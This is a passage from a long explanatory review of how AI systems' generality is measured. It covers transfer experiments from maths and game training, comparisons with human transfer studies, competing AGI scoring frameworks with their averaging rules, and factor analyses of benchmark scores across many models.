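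The average makes the models look more uniformly bad than they were. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply, and set the minimum for each game at 1 per cent of the human median. A model that reached 30 per cent of the human median in two-thirds of the games and the minimum in the rest would average 9.7 per cent. The actual results were roughly similar, with almost no progress in 30 to 40 per cent of games. The models date from 2025, and the sharp rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 suggests that newer ones would do better.

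A test from Epoch AI, a research group, measures learning over a longer period. Models play the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook and a place to keep notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed almost no improvement from one playthrough to the next and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. Each playthrough covers the same part of the same game, so the test involves about the nearest transfer possible.

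### Training on mathematics

Researchers can train a copy of a language model on one school subject and measure how its performance changes in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at maths had not improved in other areas. The training method seemed to make the most difference, so they tested it directly with Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model that has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in answering questions.

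Huan and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the model on the same maths problems. Some copies imitated worked solutions from a larger model. Others were trained by reinforcement learning, writing their own solutions and getting a reward when the final answer was right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later repeated the reinforcement learning with the same base model and collection of problems. They also tried it on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The table gives the changes in score from both studies, in percentage points.

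| Test | Qwen, imitation (2025) | Qwen, reinforcement (2025) | Qwen, reinforcement (2026) | Gemma, reinforcement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | +24.6 | +27.4 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | +13.3 | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −7.8 | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +57.9 | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Medical exams (HEAD-QA) | −2.8 | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
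| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | −8.3 | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | −29.5 | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −26.9 | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | −33.4 | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

Huan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on maths generalises well and that imitation often makes a model forget other abilities. The conclusion about imitation has held up better. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also found much larger losses from imitation, although some of these seem to be failures to answer in the expected form. Both of their imitation-trained models scored zero at spotting false statements, a yes-or-no test on which guessing would have done better.

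The first half depends heavily on the planning test. The same untrained Qwen model scored 10.7 per cent on it in the first study and 54.3 per cent in the second. After training, it scored about 65 per cent in both. The first score was probably so low because that study's setup failed to recognise many of the untrained model's answers, in which case most of the 54.7-point gain was not an improvement in planning. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside maths by the average relative gain in maths. For the reinforcement-trained model on the other reasoning tests, this ratio is about 80 per cent, but it would be about 15 per cent without the planning test.

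Gemma's scores fell on six of the eight tests outside maths. One reason may be that it gained only two points in maths, so it had little new skill to transfer. Gemma had also already learned how to answer questions, which is probably part of what Qwen learned from the maths training.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model prefers, which helps on tasks that suit those strategies and hurts on tasks that need others. To check, they collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the lost strategies caused the lower scores on other tasks.

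### Other subjects and games

Mathematics may be a special case, so Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) varied the training subject in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains. Scores in maths, programming and science rose after training in other domains. Scores in logic puzzles, reading tables and predicting a program's output rose much less unless the model trained on that kind of problem. Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well as training on the target domain alone, and sometimes better.

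The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on harder maths problems instead of the full range, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME, a difficult maths competition, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 problems per domain. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles covered 36 other types. The table shows the change in percentage points on each test.

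| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every number is positive, but the gain in the science column is not evidence that the model got better at science. The test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The untrained model scored only about 10 per cent, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Training on maths raised this to 19.6 per cent, which is still worse than guessing.

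The order of training also mattered. When a model learned science and then maths, its science score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 per cent, a backward transfer of −12.9 points. When it learned maths first, its maths score hardly changed and its science score ended at 40.8 per cent, slightly higher than with science training alone.

Training on games can also help with problems that are not games. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games that show the screen as a grid of text symbols. They tested it on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, geometry and graph problems. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on maths or programming with the same method.

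| Training | Score on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Maths | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The other copies serve the same purpose as the maze game in the tennis example. Game training raised the score by 7.4 points, but maths training raised it by 6.3, so only about one point of the gain is specific to games rather than maths. That difference is probably real, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.0 points. On separate tests of competition maths and software engineering, the results for game training were inconclusive.

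Some researchers have tested whether general working habits transfer. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model that had learned to use a teacher's comments on maths problems also improved more over several rounds of feedback on programming problems. Its first attempts were no better, so it seems to have transferred its use of feedback rather than gained programming skill. Transfer can also be mostly one-way. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that learning to pick the best of several maths solutions helped a model pick good programs, but learning to pick programs helped little with maths.

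### Why far transfer is hard to establish

A test can show far transfer only if it is far from everything the learner has practised, not just its latest training. This is very difficult with language models because their original training text covers nearly every subject. A model that improves at programming after a week of training on maths problems has already been trained on a huge amount of code. The maths may have taught it something that applies to code, or may only have made it more likely to use programming skills it already had.

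Several results point to the second explanation. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, logic puzzles about liars raised the maths score almost as much as maths problems did, which would be surprising if the model had been learning maths from scratch. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Qwen models improved at maths even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, and so contained no information about how to solve the problems.

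Another way to find out what a model could already do before training is to give it many attempts at each problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the Qwen model 1,024 attempts at each problem in the 2024 AIME. Before maths training, it solved 16 per cent of the problems on a typical single attempt and 90 per cent at least once. After training, the figures were 33 and 83 per cent. For most of these problems, therefore, training made the model more likely to find a solution it could already produce. But on BoxNet, a planning task the model rarely solved, maths training raised the share of problems it solved at least once from 34 to 51 per cent. This looks more like a new ability, although even 1,024 attempts can miss a solution the model finds very rarely.

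Most of the evidence is against strong far transfer to subjects that were rare in a model's training. Yang and colleagues' model scored 98 per cent on the liar puzzles after training on them, but only 26 to 33 per cent after training on anything else. Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested models on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. Their own 7-billion-parameter model, trained on all six domains, scored 39 per cent. Three models that other groups built from the same base and trained mainly in maths and science scored 1 per cent or less.

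Both groups suggest that training on other subjects helps less with logic puzzles because such puzzles are rare in the original training text. This is plausible but unproven. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that training on other subjects helped least on the hardest tests, so difficulty could be part of the reason.

Transfer is harder to identify when a model learns from another model. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes small models that improved at maths while training only on programming or science questions, with a stronger model correcting their answers. The choice of this teacher affected the result more than the subject of the questions did. The small models were probably absorbing some of the teacher's mathematical ability, which is different from applying programming skills to maths.

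Leaving a subject out of a model's original training would be a cleaner test, but expensive and hard to do thoroughly, because arithmetic and logical arguments appear in texts about almost everything. Invented tasks with unfamiliar rules are a cheaper substitute. The published experiments also use fairly small models and short training runs, so they may miss transfer that appears only at the scale of the leading models.

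### The comparison with people

In people, training in one skill usually improves that skill and very little else. Gobet and Sala found that far transfer averaged zero across studies of brain training, music and chess, which fits a pattern psychologists have seen for more than a century. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. The participants got better at this but improved much less with other shapes and sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share specific elements.

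A memory study from around 1980 shows how a skill can fail to carry over even to a similar task. After more than 200 hours of practice, a student could repeat about 80 random digits after hearing them once, up from seven. He was a keen runner and grouped the digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He could remember only about six items when tested with letters instead of digits.

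People can also fail to use a solution that they already have. In experiments from the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked how a doctor could use rays to destroy a tumour without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of people found this unaided, compared with about 30% of those who had just read a story about a general who splits up his army and attacks a fortress from several sides. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%. Most people could therefore apply the idea, but many did not notice that it was relevant without a hint.

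A gain of 6 to 11 points in programming from maths training looks impressive compared with these results, but a base model is a poor match for adult volunteers, who already know how to take a test. Gemma is a closer match because it had already learned to follow instructions. Maths training lowered most of its other scores, although its score for questions about a passage rose by 26 points.

Broad education seems to help people more than practice in a single skill does. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies with more than 600,000 participants and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by one to five points. Schooling covers many subjects over many years, so it resembles a language model's original training more than it resembles training on a few thousand maths problems. Some of the gain may be near transfer, since schools teach vocabulary and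 arithmetic, which many IQ tests include.

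## How is breadth across mental abilities scored?

Testers can list the mental abilities that people have and check how many of them a system matches, whether those abilities came from transfer or from broad training. *AI Evaluation* (2014) discussed testing machines by ability instead of by task. Google DeepMind and a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety have since turned the idea into detailed proposals. In 2025, the Hendrycks group scored GPT-5 as more than halfway to AGI. Another researcher averaged nearly the same numbers differently and scored it as less than a quarter of the way.

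### Levels of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), reviews nine existing definitions of AGI. All nine require some range of ability, but some do not specify how well the system has to perform. The paper therefore rates systems on two axes, generality and performance. Generality is either narrow or general. Performance starts at Level 0, for software that is not AI, such as a calculator, and rises through five more levels.

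| Level | Performance needed |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English essays are compared only with those of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI because they were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaGo was far better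 at its one task, playing Go, but that made it a narrow system, not a general one.

Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or say how many count as "most", and they acknowledged that clear ratings would need a standard set of tests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who discuss the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), also objected to treating generality as all or nothing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they instead proposed five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

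### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Psychologists have a widely used list of human mental abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. It combines Raymond Cattell and John Horn's work on fluid and crystallised intelligence with John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies. The model has three layers, with the general factor at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, and below those are more than 80 narrow ones, such as memory span and the ability to think quickly of words that share a feature.

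The groupings come from factor analysis of people's test scores. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow the model, at least implicitly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists one version's 16 broad abilities, which include smell, touch and the control of movement.

### Ten domains and 100 points

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the CHC model to turn an informal definition of AGI into a score. Under that definition, a system is an AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the CHC model, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

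The scoring system covers ten domains worth 10 points each. It leaves out physical abilities and splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval. The domains have equal weights to reward breadth, and because nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI system. A score of 100 would count as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Passing school exams in physics or history | 8 | 9 |
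| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving competition problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Completing a visual pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
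| Visual processing | Recognising a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Naming a colour as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| *Total* | | *27* | *57* |

Some of the tests come from psychology, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles and present them both as pictures and in words. In each format, a system gets 2 points if it reaches the 90th percentile of people, 1 point if it is above average, and 0 otherwise. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points.

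In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker uses feedback on each attempt to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. The rule later changes without warning. A system earns 1 point for making fewer than 15 errors, and GPT-5 did not earn it. Other tests are existing AI benchmarks, such as a set of arithmetic word problems on which a score of 95 per cent is enough for full marks.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of fixing a single dataset, so that testers can use the best questions available and anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may reach different totals. The marking is also coarse. A model earns four of the points only if its rate of invented answers is below 5 per cent on a set of factual questions, with web search switched off. Under the rule as written, a model with a rate of 6 per cent would get zero for this part, as would a model with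 a rate of 60 per cent.

Full marks would require much more than the typical adult can do. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues require the top grade in school exams, which puts a student at about the 80th percentile of those who take them. They say a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a degree. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

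The tests of memory storage are not especially hard for people. A tester might introduce the system to several fictional characters, tell it a 3,000-word story or teach it a cipher. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, or a week's worth in some tests, the tester opens a new session and asks about them. Neither model scored any points. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this failure to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI. One remedy they suggest is a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

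These scores are old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no 2026 model has an official score. Some of the gaps have probably closed. Hendrycks and colleagues link the card-sorting test to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100 per cent with the provider adapter. But card sorting is worth only one point, so solving it completely would hardly change the total.

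### Ten faculties and a percentile for each

Morris and Legg also helped to write DeepMind's March 2026 framework, which drew on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
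- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The list also includes problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the other abilities. It excludes speed because speed depends partly on hardware, though speed would be measured alongside everything else.

For each of the framework's ten faculties, testers would use private tests to find the percentage of a representative sample of adults that the system outperforms. These percentages form the system's *cognitive profile* and are not combined into a total score. A system below the median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten could match at least half the sample across the whole range, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

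Percentiles in a cognitive profile use a different comparison group from percentiles in the 2023 levels. A system that knows more law than the median adult could still know less than nearly every lawyer. Its legal knowledge would be above the median in a cognitive profile, but it might not count as Competent at legal work under the 2023 levels.

Burnell and colleagues could not build real profiles straight away because too few good tests existed, especially for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. On 17 March 2026, Burnell and a colleague announced a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition platform, to design tests for these four faculties and executive functions. Entrants had a month to build their tests and try them on leading models. Prizes totaled $200,000, half for the top two entries in each of the five tracks and half for the four best overall.

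The contest produced new tests. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes two that its author and a partner submitted, one of metacognition and one of executive functions. The executive functions test won a track prize. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry on executive functions. A full profile would need tests of all ten faculties and results from a large sample of people. The March paper profiles only three hypothetical systems, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a profile of a real model since.

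### Jagged profiles and averages

GPT-5's results show a jagged profile, meaning superhuman strengths alongside weaknesses most people don't have. It could solve competition maths problems that many adults can't, but it couldn't remember a shopping list from a few days before. Its total of 57 doesn't show this unevenness, and how much such a weakness should lower the total is disputed.

Suppose one system scores 90 per cent in nine domains and 10 per cent in the tenth, while another scores 80 per cent in all ten. The arithmetic mean is the usual average. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals.

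| Averaging rule | Nine domains at 90, one at 10 | All ten at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82 | 80 |
| Geometric mean | 72 | 80 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 80 |
| Minimum | 10 | 80 |

The jagged system scores higher than the even system only under the arithmetic mean, the rule Hendrycks and colleagues use. It would also do well under the rule in Levels of AGI. If the scores were percentiles of skilled adults and each domain covered the same number of tasks, the jagged system would be an Expert AGI because it reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks, while the even system would be only Competent.

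Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one essential ability should not make up for the lack of another. In people, reasoning depends on working memory, and in complex machines the weakest part often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar comparison between a mind and an engine. Fourati's proposal uses a family of averages that includes all four rules in the table. For *n* domain scores *s*, the average is

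*M*(*p*) = (Σ *s*^*p* / *n*)^(1/*p*).

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati's final score is the average of *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which comes to 70 for the jagged system in the example. On the published domain scores, GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total Hendrycks and colleagues give.)

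The final score of 24 depends heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives a geometric mean of 16. Replacing them with 1 per cent of full marks would have given a geometric mean of about 39 and a final score of about 36. The tests are much too coarse to show which replacement is closer to the truth.

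Coarse marking causes a similar problem within each domain. Fourati suggests that even 24 is too high, because GPT-5's reasoning score would fall from 70 to 19 per cent if the tests within that domain were also combined with a weighted geometric mean. Almost all of this fall comes from one missing point for card sorting. With that point, the score would have been 76 per cent. Yet a model that makes slightly too many errors on the test gets the same zero as one that sorts the cards at random.

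Fourati also argues that 24 is more realistic than 58 because it is closer to the ARC-AGI-2 scores of two versions of GPT-5, which ranged from about 10 to 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, since the two scales measure different things. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but a system with full marks in nine domains and no memory storage could get only 38 on Fourati's measure, however well it did on ARC-AGI-2.

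A more basic difficulty is deciding which abilities are essential. A person deaf from birth might score close to zero in auditory processing, and a strict rule would then rate that person's general intelligence close to zero as well. This is clearly wrong, because deaf people can reason, learn and communicate in other ways. A strict rule is much easier to justify for memory storage, which is needed for learning almost anything over a long period, but a formula that treats all ten abilities alike can't apply the rule to memory storage alone.

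*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities separately instead of averaging across them. A family's score is the system's worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a given level, the system must pass a separate threshold for every family. Testers would have to choose these thresholds, and could set a high one for memory and a low one for hearing.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total can mislead. In their example, a system that scores 90 overall but zero in memory storage would be seriously impaired. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which seems the best answer. Fourati agrees that no single number can fully describe general intelligence.

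### Whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine

People who do well on Raven's matrices also tend to do well on many other mental tasks, which is why psychologists value the test. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not be true of AI systems. They therefore treat a high score as evidence of abstract reasoning, not of overall intelligence, and give reasoning no more weight than any other domain.

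Some tests may also be easier for a machine for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Repeating a short list of words tests people's memory because they have to hold the list in mind, but a language model still has the list in its input while it answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but this may not mean they have the ability the test measures in people.

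Hendrycks and colleagues give 3 points for generating images and videos, which an AI system can do directly but a person usually needs tools and practice to do. They acknowledge this difference but count the result as an indirect measure of imagination.

Their main defence against memorised answers is to reword questions or use similar new ones. Burnell and colleagues would keep the tests private and measure each faculty with several tasks in different formats, so that a quirk of one task matters less. These are good precautions, but they don't show that a faculty score predicts anything useful. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect it to, but say researchers still need to demonstrate such links. For example, a system that can't plan should struggle with long projects.

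### Whether human categories are the right ones

The CHC categories reflect how test scores vary among people. A machine's abilities may group differently, which researchers can check by looking for patterns in the scores of many models. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the human list because people are the only existing example of general intelligence.

Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition will probably not matter for AI. They also note that some AI systems have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They call their list a starting point and expect to revise it.

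The two lists of ten also differ considerably. Hendrycks and colleagues give hearing and speed 10 of the 100 points each, but only 2 points to understanding what other people know and believe, though some other tests also involve social skills. DeepMind makes social cognition one of its ten faculties, along with attention and metacognition. A model with very poor social understanding could therefore lose only a few points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme but fail to match human generality on DeepMind's.

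Proposals that start from the same model of human abilities can score breadth differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also uses CHC, but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a system with perfect scores in language, quantitative, visual and fluid reasoning but no ability to sense or move would get 50 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

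*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a similar point about *A Definition of AGI*. The CHC model fixes the general structure, and the people proposing the definition can't change it to suit themselves. But they still choose the weights, the averaging rule, how to adapt each test and the conditions for testing memory. They also don't say whether answering when prompted is enough. These choices can decide whether a system counts as AGI, so testers should disclose them.

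### Whether tools should count

Hendrycks and colleagues turn off web search and other external tools for many tests, though they allow search for questions about current affairs. They worry about what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness and can look more general than it is. For example, a model that invents facts can look them up instead, and a model with no lasting memory can reread a very long record of earlier work.

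Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system and give people the same tools, but they would decide case by case because a tool can defeat the purpose of a test. Whether tools are allowed matters most for memory storage. An agent that saves notes to a file could probably answer questions about a story two days later. GPT-5 scored zero partly because the rules require a new session without external tools, and the agent's answers would not count under those rules. They could count in a DeepMind profile if the file were part of the system and people could take notes too.

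Hendrycks and colleagues reply that such workarounds are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and that looking up facts cannot replace learning from experience. Researchers can test this claim about what agents can do in practice. The provider adapter made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, but that benchmark's games are much shorter than weeks of work. A better test would give an agent the same several-week project with and without its notes, and compare both results with those of people who could also keep notes.

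## Do AI models have a single general ability?

Researchers have treated large numbers of AI models as test-takers and analyzed their scores to find out whether the models' abilities group as people's do. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Researchers disagree about how many abilities explain this pattern and whether it shows a general ability at all.

### Three factors or one

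*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind. Burnell later led the DeepMind framework of ten faculties. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) covered many more models but used fewer tests. Both studies used factor analysis.

| | Burnell and colleagues | Ilić and Gignac |
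|---|---|---|
| Models | 29 | 591 |
| Tests | 27 | 12 |
| Average correlation between tests | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Factors, with share of variance | Comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%), reasoning (17%) | General factor (65.6%), plus a weaker one for reading and knowledge |

Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained more of the variation in models' test scores than the 40 to 50 per cent usual in people. Part of this difference is probably due to measurement, because random error weakens correlations and many of the models' tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, which left little random error in the scores. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

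The two sets of scores are more alike than the conclusions suggest. The 27 tasks in Burnell and colleagues' study had an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component must account for at least 58 per cent of the variance. Their method divided this shared variance among three factors, which still correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51.

The choice of tests explains some of the remaining difference. Four of Burnell and colleagues' tasks measured language modelling, which mainly means predicting ordinary text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be worse at this and better at reasoning, so the two appeared as separate abilities. Ilić and Gignac used no language-modelling tasks. Nine of their 12 tests came from a single collection of multiple-choice exams, MMLU, and three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them almost the same test. The ADeLe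 Team, which developed a different way to measure abilities, attributes the disagreement to narrow sets of tests and to how quickly the population of models changes.

Neither result came from a close statistical fit. Burnell and colleagues had data on few language models, and their three factors reproduced the correlations poorly, although a second method better suited to small samples gave similar results. Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit a general factor above four narrower abilities, but that model failed, and a single factor also fitted badly. They got an acceptable fit only by adding the second factor and allowing three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore calls theirs a two-factor model.

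Later studies have also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 popular benchmarks. It attributes this partly to a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, but that HumanEval, a programming test, has a correlation of only 0.04 with a harder version of MMLU. These two figures can't both describe the same five equally scaled tests, because two tests so weakly correlated would limit the first component to about 81 per cent. The size of the general factor evidently depends a good deal on which scores are included.

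### One scale for models and benchmarks

If one dimension accounts for most of the differences, a single number for each model should predict its scores on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this idea. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation behind it:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the difference between them into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

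Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The table shows what the equation predicts for the two models on three imaginary benchmarks, each with a slope of 4.

| Benchmark difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 2.0 | 17% | 93% |
| 3.0 | 0.4% | 20% |

The easy benchmark hardly separates the two models, and the hard one could not separate GPT-4 from anything weaker. Combining many benchmarks avoids this problem. Using only the observed scores, a computer adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the observed ones. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible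 combinations.

The public index now combines Epoch AI's data from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. A specialised model can score low even if it is excellent in its own field.

A single index accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variance in model performance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The choice of benchmarks doesn't seem to matter much. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the index with a measure built from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Epoch AI also found that benchmarks from different categories correlate almost as strongly (median 0.68) as those from the same category (median 0.79).

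### What the general dimension leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains of benchmark scores after removing the general dimension. In benchmarks created since 2023, the first component, the general dimension, explained about half the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or doing simulated office work but relatively bad at understanding video and solving very hard maths problems. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the paper calls it "Claudiness".

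Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

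Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced maths. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if models had a single general ability. This evidence is not conclusive either, because training on specialised data could still improve models broadly.

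A benchmark that no developer had prepared for would be a better test. ARC-AGI-3 came close when it was new, and the models' very low scores fit the contingent explanation. But every model scored near zero, so there was almost no variation to correlate with other scores. By the time scores had risen, developers knew the format and could prepare for it.

### From a common factor to a common ability

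Psychologists developed factor analysis for people, whereas many AI models are modified copies of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public repository and tried three ways of removing near-duplicates, which left 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. The results hardly changed. For the smallest sample, however, they judged similarity by the models' names and parameter counts, and models with different names can descend from the same original.

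A sample of models with shared ancestry is less informative than one with the same number of unrelated models, and the shared ancestry can also create correlations between test scores. Suppose a sample contains 300 descendants of a strong model and 300 of a weak one. Scores will correlate across all the tests on which the strong original does better, even if its developer had to work on each skill separately. Ilić and Gignac's data may have a similar problem, because the scores on their five tests of history and general knowledge suggest two clusters of models, one low and one high.

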